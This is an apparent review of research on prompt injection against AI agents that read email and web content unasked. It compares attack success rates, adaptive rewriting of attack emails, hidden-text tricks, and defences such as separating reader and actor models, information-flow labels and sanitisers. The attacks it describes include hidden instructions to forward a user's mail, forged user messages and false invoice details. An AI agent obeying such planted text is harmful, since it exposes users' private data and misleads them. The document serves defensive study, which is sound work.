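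The contest required the agent's reply to hide the attack. That makes sense when a user is waiting for the reply, but a silent background run may not show the user one, so the share of attempts that led to the harmful action, whether or not the reply hid it, is more relevant there. That share was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the most resistant models. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the contest's conditions only about a quarter of the time, so someone reading its replies would often have had a clue.

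In the contest, injected commands succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in 1.3% of attempts, while in Zhang and colleagues' study, false posts with unanimous comments misled it in 47% of runs. The tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but training a model to refuse hidden commands seems to do little to protect it against plausible falsehoods.

The contest's success rates were too high for real life in one respect, because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely have that information. But the rates also include every rough draft, which makes them too low, since a real attacker can refine an email before sending it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. Only 16%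 worked on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the contest.

Rewriting the attack made an even bigger difference in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email tests. They had an attacking model revise its emails after each failure, up to 15 times in each of three tries. Its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.67% to 96.7%. The emails usually succeeded because they included a forged earlier message from the user. Without further changes, the best of them worked on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 93%. The attacker had an easier task than in the contest, since sending a polite confirmation looks much more innocent than hiding a deadline. It could also read the assistant's standing instructions.

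In developers' own tests, attackers' success depends heavily on what the agent is doing and how many attempts they get. In Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, no attack worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

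Newer Claude models resist prompt injection better. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that reviewed the report on Claude Fable 5, gives a 0.41% success rate for attacks on that model in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed 0.8 times on average. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest.

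In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks that came through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed straight into the chat, which rarely worked, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Email and web pages are outside content, so the higher rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads an inbox.

These rates go out of date within months. Fable 5 has had two updates since June, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a separate section on prompt injection in agents in the report on the current version, Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the successor to GPT-5.6. Anyone choosing a model for an inbox agent needs the rate for that exact version, measured with hostile text arriving through tools and reported with the number of attempts.

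### From one hostile item to many

Even if an agent rarely gives way to a hostile item, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number it reads. Suppose the agent gives way to any one item with probability *p* and reads *n* of them. If the items are independent, it resists all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1% and there are five hostile items, the agent resists them all with probability 0.99^5, or 95.1%, so the chance that at least one gets through is 4.9%. With a hundred hostile items, that chance is 63.4%.

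| Chance per hostile item | 5 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.0% |

Only hostile items count towards *n*. A mailbox that receives 10,000 emails a year may get only a handful written to manipulate an agent, and a spam filter may remove most of those.

Unrequested reading raises *n* because nobody chooses what the agent reads. Imagine that 100 hostile emails get past the spam filter in a year. Someone who asks the agent only about emails that look worthwhile might show it five of them, while an agent that checks the inbox every half hour reads all 100. It may also reread any email still there at the next check. Attackers also have more reason to send many versions. A person who received 30 slightly different copies of an invoice would get suspicious and be unlikely to ask for a summary of each, but a background agent might read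 them all.

The evidence is against the formula's assumption that each item succeeds or fails independently. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 in the screen-operating test had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual figure was 78.6%, which is what about eight independent attempts would give. Some of the attacker's goals were presumably easy and others nearly impossible, so repeating the attacks on the hardest goals added little.

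The contest had the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. Independent attempts with a 0.5% success rate would have beaten the model in about 80% of the scenarios, but participants beat it in 35%. Attempts were probably not spread evenly, which may explain part of the gap. But attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the organisers repeated them on the same model. Whether an attack works therefore depends much more on the particular text and task than on luck.

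For a single user, this clustering usually makes the true risk lower than the formula gives, because many of the hundred emails will be variations on an attack that doesn't work. But it makes the problem worse for a company where thousands of people use the same assistant, because although most hostile emails will fool none of the assistants, one will eventually fool many of them on the same morning.

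Attackers who learn from their failures raise the risk, because *p* then rises with each attempt. The rewritten emails that beat Sonnet 4.6 depended on feedback after every attempt. A stranger writing to someone's inbox agent may get no feedback unless the agent sends replies or opens links. An agent that answers strangers automatically therefore lets them practise. They could also practise on their own copy of the product, if anyone can buy it.

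### The missing comparison

None of these four studies gave the same hostile item to the same agent under both requested and unrequested reading. Zhang and colleagues show this contrast in a diagram, but their agents saw the false posts only in the background. In the email tests and the contest's inbox scenario, a user had asked about a group of emails, which is closer to incidental reading. Wang and colleagues compared neutral and manipulated text, but the assistant was proactive in both cases.

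The experiment would be simple to run on MissClaw or something like it. The same email would reach the agent in one of three ways: the user asks about it, the agent finds it while answering a question about something else, or a scheduled check finds it. A later task would show whether the email had changed what the agent did. Some users should be real people, because the main advantage of requested reading is supposed to be that a person may notice something wrong.

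It isn't obvious whether background reading is more dangerous than requested reading. A vague background prompt gives the agent little to compare a stranger's request with, which should make each item more dangerous. But an agent skimming 20 posts paid less attention to the false one than an agent that read it alone, so each item might be less dangerous in the background than when a user asks the agent to read it. Even then, background reading could be riskier overall because it involves more items. Nobody has run the comparison, so the percentages for each item here are invented. If requested reading meant five hostile items with a 4% chance each, the formula would give a total risk of 18%, while a hundred items read in the background with a 1% chance each would give 63%.

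## Tests of separating the model that reads from the power to act

Several research groups have tried to protect agents by having one model read a stranger's email and leaving the actions to software that the email can't control. Sandboxing a video decoder works in a similar way. An attacker who takes over the decoder gains little, because it can't reach the user's messages or the internet.

### Why an ordinary sandbox is not enough

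Agents can also run in sandboxes, which limit what an agent's code can do and keep the agent away from files it doesn't need. But a mail assistant has to send mail, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows this, an injected prompt can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible email, because the program and the connection are both approved.

In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) separate confinement from authorisation. Confinement forces everything an agent does through a few controlled exits, and authorisation decides what may leave through them. A sandbox provides only confinement.

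### A separate session for background reading

The simplest change is to give each background run its own conversation, so an overnight email is gone from the context window by morning. If every email gets its own conversation, a hostile email also can't affect how the agent handles the others.

This does not limit the agent's power to act, because the agent still has its tools during the run, and a single run is enough to forward a file. The run also needs its own memory, because a note saved to shared memory would carry the stranger's text into later conversations.

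Nobody has published a good measure of how much separate sessions help. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that begin in one session and take effect in another.

### One invoice through a reader model

A stronger design gives the reading and the acting to different models. Suppose an invoice for $4,200, due on Friday, arrives overnight with invisible text that tells AI assistants to forward recent emails to an outside address. The system could handle it like this:

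1. The software gives the email to a reader model, whose only tool stores a record. The reader can't send mail, search the mailbox or open links.
2. The reader fills in a form with the type of message, the supplier, the amount and the due date.
3. Ordinary code checks the form. The type and supplier must be on a list, the amount must be a number and the date must exist.
4. A second model, the actor, receives the form but never sees the email. It adds the invoice to the payment calendar and drafts a note to the person who approves payments.

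Even if the hidden text takes over the reader, the reader cannot forward mail because it has no tool for that, and it cannot pass the instruction on because the form has no field for it. The attacker can still make the reader enter a false amount or date, much as someone who controls an image decoder can corrupt the image.

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a looser version of this design, whose form included free text. They used attack emails from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 different attacks, 649 worked on an ordinary OpenClaw agent running GPT-5-mini. Cheng and Tsao then tried those 649 on three other designs.

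| Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One agent, structured summary | 92 (14.2%) |
| Separate reader and actor, free-form summary | 2 (0.3%) |
| Separate reader and actor, structured summary | 0 |

Separating the models accounted for most of the improvement. But with the full design, injected content still reached the reader's summary in 63.7% of cases. A checker recorded suspicious content, such as email addresses, without blocking it, so that the researchers could measure these leaks. The actor received the leaked text but didn't act on it. It might have acted on emails written to attack this design, which Cheng and Tsao didn't test.

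They also gave no figure for how well the assistant did its normal work, which matters because an actor that never sent any mail would have scored zero too. The 649 attacks were chosen because they had worked once, so some might have failed on a second try even without protection. Such luck may explain some of the fall to 92, but it can't explain the fall to two.

*Twin Agent* (2026) limits how much text the reading model can pass on and blocks anything a detector flags as an injection. Its security depends on the assumption that a very short text can't both evade the detector and hijack the acting model. The assumption is plausible for commands, but a false claim can be as short as "due today".

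Sometimes the agent needs to pass on the invoice itself. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), trusted software stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. The agent proposes sending that reference to the approver. Once a policy engine approves that exact request, a separate program retrieves and sends the invoice. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the program doesn't send the invoice.

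Ma and Schmid tested this on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 70% to 61%. Ordinary code writes the summaries, so an email can't hijack a model at that step. But a summary can include up to 512 characters from a text field, enough for several false sentences.

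### CaMeL's plans

A fixed form suits invoices because they resemble each other. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, handles more varied requests by writing a new program for each one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding Bob's email address in a chat channel and sending him a meeting time.

The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a program that reads the channel, uses a second model to find Bob's address and sends the message there. The second model reads the channel's posts but has no tools, so a hostile post can't add a step to the program.

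The post can still supply a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the tags against a policy, which might block sending to any address that came from a public channel.

Hempel and colleagues published new AgentDojo results for CaMeL in October 2026:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | With CaMeL | Tasks completed, unprotected | With CaMeL |
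|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the two better models completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions in these tests, so the results understate how useful CaMeL would be with a user present, but they fairly represent a background run.

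Better tool documentation can prevent some of the loss. CaMeL's planner writes its program before seeing any tool's output, so it has to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed these formats in the tool descriptions to perform reasonably, and describes adding them as a modest, one-time job.

CaMeL also holds up well when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite attacks over six rounds against ten defences. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it lost the most usefulness on four of the five models. Rewording an attack gains little because CaMeL's checks depend on where a value came from, so they don't have to recognise hostile language. The checks also depend on someone having written the right policies.

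Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for many possibilities beforehand, and the resulting agent kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. Attackers couldn't add new actions, but they could trick the agent into taking the wrong branch. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for dismissing such notices.

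### FIDES and information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that labels data by whether it is trusted and by who may read it. When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dina may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both.

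A simple system would label the whole conversation untrusted once the model read a stranger's email, and then block every consequential action. This is safe, but a single email would disable much of the assistant.

FIDES instead hides untrusted content in variables. The planning model sees a variable's name and can pass it to a tool without reading what is inside. If the next step depends on the content, a second model without tools reads it and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. For example, the planner can have the second model check whether any new email requests a meeting. If the answer is yes, the second model puts the details into another variable, and the planner passes that to the calendar. A stranger can influence the yes-or-no answer and the details of the event, but can't write text that the planner reads.

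With its policies switched on, FIDES let through no real attacks in AgentDojo. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Tasks | Unprotected | Simple labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%, and today's models might do better. But a better model can't recover tasks that FIDES blocks on purpose, such as the many banking tasks that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

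Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use, so in this respect the test was easier for FIDES than real use would be. The tested version also left out the restricted answers because few benchmark tasks needed them. An inbox agent would need them often, so the results provide little evidence of how well that part works.

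Developers can now use FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026). Some other systems use more detailed rules for each tool. *SPA* (2026) notes that these rules can express restrictions that simple labels can't, but their security depends on every rule being correct and complete.

### Standing rules in place of a request

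CaMeL needs a trusted request to plan from. When an email arrives before the user has asked for anything, there is no such request, and if the planner used the email instead, an untrusted sender would determine the plan.

A vague background prompt is a poor substitute for a specific request. Ma and colleagues grouped AgentDojo's tasks by how specific the user's instructions were. In the vaguest group, the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Standard attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. A prompt to deal with anything urgent in the inbox belongs in the vaguest group. Three defences that restrict actions kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every group, but for the vague tasks two of them often did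 so by allowing only read-only tools, which also kept the agent from doing the job.

A standing rule can work better if it is specific. Suppose a company writes, "When an invoice arrives from a listed supplier, record the amount and due date and draft a note to the approver." CaMeL's planner could turn this into a program once, and the software could run the same program on every invoice, so the email would supply values such as the amount and due date without determining the steps.

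One advantage over a live request is that the company can inspect and test the program before it handles any stranger's email. Nikolaou and colleagues automate part of that check. Their software maps the possible paths through a plan and tests them against rules such as "never cut a computer off from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the software sends that path back to the planner, which tries again.

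A rule can also let the agent choose among several plans. In FIDES, the second model could sort each email into a category, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message, and each category would have its own plan. A stranger could then trigger any of these plans by writing a suitable email, so each plan has to be safe to run at a stranger's request. Drafting a calendar entry is usually safe, but forwarding private mail isn't. Emails that fit no category would wait for the user.

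This excludes tasks where the message determines the steps, such as fixing a reported bug or handling an unfamiliar emergency. By Costa and colleagues' count, in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, the right actions depended on what the agent read. In the office tasks, someone had already decided what to ask for, so the share would probably be higher for an assistant that handles whatever arrives.

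*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn comparison because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins. Progent limits the agent's tools based on the user's request. Without an attack, an agent using Progent completed 6.7% of the tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 53.3%.

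Less strict designs keep more of the agent's usefulness by having a model judge unclear cases. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *SIEVE*. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the document may contain both the real account and a false "service fee" payable to an attacker. Both payments use the same tool and source, so a rule about tools or sources can't tell them apart. SIEVE approves clear cases with ordinary code and passes the rest to a model, which can lead to a question for the user. It let through 0.34% of attacks on AgentDojo and completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks.

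Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, holds back uncertain actions while the agent continues working, and a second model later decides whether to release them. With GPT-4.1, it let through 2.7% of AgentDojo attacks and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When it refused every uncertain action, it completed 42.7% of those tasks. Attacks rewritten to beat Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time on a related benchmark with a weaker agent.

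These results may not apply when an agent reads content without being asked, because the judging model compares each action with the user's task, and a background run may have only a vague task. The rewritten attacks that still succeeded against Kairos targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge mistook the document's instructions for the user's. It could make the same mistake when an agent acts on whatever arrives in the inbox.

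Asking a person is also harder overnight. *SPIDES* (2026), a system for agents that use web browsers, needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task. Its tests of task completion with limited approvals assumed that the person always recognised unsafe requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures how many tasks an agent can complete within its policy without any approvals, which is more relevant to a background run. *APPA* (2026) lets organisations register workflow requirements and grants of authority in advance, and its software uses them to find a permitted way to proceed when a label blocks an action.

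None of these benchmarks tests a standing rule that runs when an email arrives, so the case for standing rules is based on how the designs work.

### False summaries and polluted memories

All these designs control what an agent does, but an attacker can also try to mislead the user. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make FIDES's second model write an empty summary. The planner would then send the user that summary as planned. An agent could resist every AgentDojo attack and still leave an urgent deadline out of the morning briefing. Hempel and colleagues explicitly exclude harm done by an agent's text alone.

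*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits CaMeL with full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows but no protection for the model's judgement. The paper represents the agent's decision as *J*(*q*, *d*), where *q* is the user's request and *d* is the outside data. Adding irrelevant text *δ* to the data should not change the decision, so *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*). An agent that reviews papers fails this test if it scores a paper higher because the paper calls itself the best in its field.

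An agent that passed could still be fooled by plausible lies. A false due date is relevant to an invoice, and a careful reader with no other evidence might believe it too. The only remedy is to check the claim against another source, such as the original order.

Memory extends the problem over time, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a stored software recommendation. If the stored note kept its untrusted label, an information-flow policy could stop the agent from installing a version that came from an untrusted source. Qu and colleagues argue that labels for sensitive data should persist across sessions, and trust labels would need to do the same. But if the user only asks for advice, the agent may still repeat the recommendation, and the label helps only if the user sees it.

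*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that CaMeL can leak information through side channels or when several permitted steps together do something nobody meant to permit.

### OpenClaw's defaults

OpenClaw's documentation recommends a reader agent, but owners have to set one up themselves. The defaults protect some boundaries much better than others.

| Feature | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
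| Marking outside content | On | Tells the model that the text is external |
| Removing imitation chat markers | On | Makes it harder for an email to pose as the user or system |
| Separate sessions for Gmail messages | On, if the owner connects Gmail | Keeps emails apart but leaves the agent's tools in place |
| Sandbox for tools | Off | Commands can run directly on the host computer |
| Messages between agents | On for every pair | A reader may be able to contact an agent with more authority |
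| Messages across conversations and services | On for agents with the messaging tool | An agent can write to people outside the current conversation |

The first two features help the model recognise outside text, but they don't remove its power to act on that text. OpenClaw advises owners to send untrusted mail to a dedicated reader with restricted tools and to limit which agents the reader can contact. If an owner sets up a reader but leaves its messaging open, a hostile email could reach the main agent through it. FORCEDENTRY escaped its sandbox through a similarly broad channel to a more privileged process.

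OpenClaw calls its defaults conservative, which is fair for chat messages from unknown senders but less so for the email an agent fetches.

### How much of the sandbox's success carries over

Taking tools away from the model that reads works almost as well as taking permissions away from a decoder. A model without a way to send mail can't send any, however persuasive the email it reads. This is also the best-supported finding, since separating the models accounted for most of the benefit in Cheng and Tsao's tests.

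The simple output carries over less well. A phone can safely display a corrupted thumbnail because nobody acts on its pixels, but someone may pay a corrupted amount on an invoice form. When a model sorts mail or records dates, the possible errors are limited, and ordinary code can catch some of them. An attacker can do much more with a written summary, although the separation still protects the user if the system that receives the summary can only display it.

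The protection also depends on the acting model never seeing the original. Apple's BlastDoor did not stop FORCEDENTRY because a process outside BlastDoor decoded the file. An acting model that opens an email because the reading model's summary is unclear would create a similar gap. It should instead send the reading model another question that allows only a restricted answer, or leave the email for the user.

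## Tests of cleaning content before an agent reads it

Content disarm makes a file safer by keeping only elements known to be harmless. Developers have tried something similar with the text an agent is about to read. Suppose an email contains an invoice with a fraudster's account number in plain view, and an instruction in white text for AI assistants to forward the user's mail. Software could remove the white text because a person couldn't see it, or turn the email into a picture. A second model could delete anything that looks like an instruction. Or the software could keep only a few fixed fields, such as the amount and the due date.

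### Removing what a person could not see

Text can be invisible because it matches the background, lies outside the page or consists of characters that don't display. Software that extracts text for a model often picks it up anyway, and the senders of Sublime's fake invoices relied on this. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) notes that models receive even invisible characters as tokens.

Invisible characters are the easiest to remove, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has a limited set of them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found 130 that left no visible trace in three kinds of display. No list of them can be perfect, because some characters show up in one program and not in another. Removing them does little harm to the text. According to *Institutional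 Books* (2026), which describes how to clean the text of scanned books, one of them marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer. Deleting it leaves the words intact. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the text before and after cleaning and raising an alert if such characters have disappeared, since someone may have been using them to hide something.

Hidden text in documents is hard to find because there are many ways to hide it. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that doesn't need to know them all. It extracts a passage's text, then runs OCR (software that recognises letters in pictures) on an image of the same part of the page. It counts any extracted words that OCR doesn't find as hidden. To save time, the tool checks only passages that resemble common instructions to AI. OCR can sometimes read text too faint for people to notice, so the tool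 blurs low-contrast areas before running it.

Murray collected 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and academic papers, and PhantomLint found the prompt in every one. The detection test was fairly easy, because Murray had found most of the documents by searching for well-known phrases, some of which were also on PhantomLint's own list. In 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference, PhantomLint raised three alarms, all false. The conference organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, and it isn't clear whether the authors had since removed them or PhantomLint missed them. Each paper took about 68 seconds on a laptop, which is slow for someone waiting for an answer but acceptable for an agent that reads mail overnight.

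Software has to check a document for hidden text before reducing it to plain text, because plain text doesn't show which words were invisible. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Meta's Prompt Guard, given only the extracted text, caught 25% of the hostile files in the test set. A detector that also used the structure of the PDF missed 2 of 973 hostile files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. But all the hostile files were made by one program. On one kind of hidden message that was not in its training data, the detector ranked the hostile file above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Neither PhantomLint nor this detector has been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

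A program has to display a web page to know what a visitor would see. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), researchers loaded pages in Chrome, waited 30 seconds and checked whether the layout concealed the text they were looking for. Some hidden text is legitimate, such as the picture descriptions that many sites include for software to read aloud to blind people. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) lists these descriptions among the places where attackers can put instructions. It reports that removing hidden text and deceptive characters made models follow fewer injected instructions, but warns that the system may then miss some relevant content.

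### Turning the page into a picture

Software can also ignore the text stored in the file, run OCR on an image of the displayed page and give the model only the words that OCR recognises. This should remove hidden text however the sender hid it, without needing a list of suspicious phrases. Dangerzone flattens documents to pixels for a similar reason. The main drawback is misread characters, which matter a lot in an account number. There is little published evidence on how well this method protects agents. PhantomLint's results suggest that OCR usually misses hidden text, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian left systems that rely only on OCR for later work.

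In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a different use of pictures more thoroughly, giving the model the picture itself. Their system, Pictionary, draws the extracted text in black on white, so hidden text stays in and becomes visible. This protects the model because current models follow instructions in text much more readily than the same instructions in a picture, probably because developers mostly use text to train models to follow instructions.

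Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking agents, some of which were protected by Pictionary, and two automated systems searched for more attacks. The researchers then tried every attack on six models. The table shows the share of AgentDojo's banking cases in which at least one attack worked.

| Model | Content as text | Content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
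| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

Pictures helped three of the weaker models a lot but hardly helped Gemini. The two strongest models already resisted most attacks in text and gained little. On customer-service tasks, completion rates for the three models tested fell by only one or two percentage points with pictures. On programming tasks, they fell by 9 or 10 points for two of the three, because a single misread character can spoil an edit.

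The protection may also weaken as models change. When the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions in pictures, the success rate of attacks through pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Training agents to operate a computer through its screen could have the same effect. Pictionary also does not protect against attacks in content that arrives as an image, such as a scanned letter.

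Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, found that giving models pictures instead of text protected them unevenly. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, replaced its answer with the attacker's phrase in 99% of cases when it read text and 78% when it read pictures. When an attacker could try up to eight versions of a command, pictures lost most of their advantage for Qwen, and for Gemini in two of the three types of attack, but not for GPT-5-nano. Larger type and sharper images also weakened the protection, while coarse images made Qwen's ordinary answers worse. On questions that required combining two pieces of evidence, Qwen's score fell from 59 with text to 37 with pictures, though three of the six models lost nothing.

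Liu and colleagues also tried turning the pictures back into text with OCR. Qwen followed 71% of injected commands in the original text, 42% in the OCR transcript and 1% in the picture. Converting the picture back into text therefore loses much of Pictionary's protection. These commands were visible on the page, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the conversion removes hidden ones. A developer might both remove hidden commands and make the model less likely to follow visible ones by giving it a picture of the page as a person would see it. The model would have to receive that exact picture, because AI systems often shrink large images, and Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that shrinking can reveal text nobody saw at full size.

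### Seeing what the person would see

Removing hidden text and reading a page back from its image are the closest equivalents of true disarm. Both try to show the agent only what a person would see on opening the item. A program can check this by comparing two versions of the page, without having to decide whether any sentence is hostile, just as a disarm tool doesn't have to judge a macro. OCR mistakes will sometimes make the check go wrong, but an attacker can't get past it just by rewording a hidden instruction.

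How much removing hidden text helps depends on whether a person also reads the content. If a user asks about an email that is open on the screen, an attacker whose instructions have to be visible risks being noticed. When an agent goes through the inbox at night, nobody is reading along, so a visible instruction might work as well as a hidden one. The user could still find the instruction the next day, which makes the attack easier to investigate but doesn't undo it.

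Neither method can catch a plausible lie in visible text. The person and the agent see the same false account number on the invoice, so comparing what they see does not expose it. The false posts in the MissClaw experiment and the business emails claiming that the assistant already had permission to act did not need hidden text either, and Meta's classifiers could barely distinguish those emails from honest ones.

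### Deleting suspected instructions

A sanitiser is usually a second model that edits each item before the agent reads it. *PISanitizer* (2025) aims to remove injected text so that it can't influence the answer, while keeping the content useful. This is hard because no formatting reliably separates hostile sentences from harmless ones, as *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) points out. Its system deletes a suspicious sentence along with any suspicious neighbours. In *CommandSans* (2025), Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues delete only the words that give instructions to an AI system. They report that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 34% to 3% and that the agent remained as useful as before.

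*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a sanitiser, a model that was given the user's request and told to remove suspicious content from whatever the agent's tools returned. With GPT-4o, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 58% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%. The agent repeatedly did worse on nine tasks when the sanitiser was on, but the sanitiser had deleted something necessary in only two of them. The researchers took the zero success rate as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too easy, so they wrote harder ones and had a model refine them.

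Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested several published defences in *PIArena*, using attacks that changed in response to each defence. Ma and colleagues included PIGuard, a filter that detects suspicious text, in their adaptive tests.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Harder or adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitiser | 0% | 30% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
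| PromptArmor | 8% | 75.5% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| PISanitizer | 4–11% | 86% | Geng and colleagues |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the table can't show which defence is best. It does show that a low score against fixed attacks is a poor guide to how a filter will do against someone trying to beat it.

Sanitisers can also damage honest messages. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a small model trained to delete commands, requests and questions from outside content. An early version sometimes invented text after making a deletion, so its developers trained it to stop. In Geng and colleagues' tests, DataFilter lowered the usefulness score from 74% to 63%. Email would be a hard case for it, because most work emails are sent to request something. If a filter deletes "Can you send the contract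 by Friday?", the agent can't remind the user about the request.

Some filters use fixed rules in place of a model. OpenClaw, for example, removes imitation chat markers. *SPILLWAY* (2026) goes much further, removing text that addresses the agent about its task and any claim that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account. The account rule could stop a common type of invoice fraud. But suppliers sometimes change banks, and the rule would remove their genuine notices too. It also covers only the one false claim its developers had thought of. Other rules match the wrapper that a benchmark puts around its attacks, which real attackers have no reason to use.

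Sanitisers work more like antivirus scanners than disarm tools. They remove only what they recognise as hostile, so unfamiliar attacks get through. The success of disarm tools is therefore little reason to trust sanitisers.

### Keeping only known-safe content

A list of safe content can be based on where the content comes from. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested software that removed content without a valid digital signature before the model read it. Across 37 models, the attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 0.88%. This method suits messages between a company's own systems, but in an inbox it would remove nearly everything strangers send.

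The alternative is to filter content by its form. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has a model specify the data expected from a tool and its format, then extract only that data. If the expected data is a date, a paragraph of instructions doesn't fit the format.

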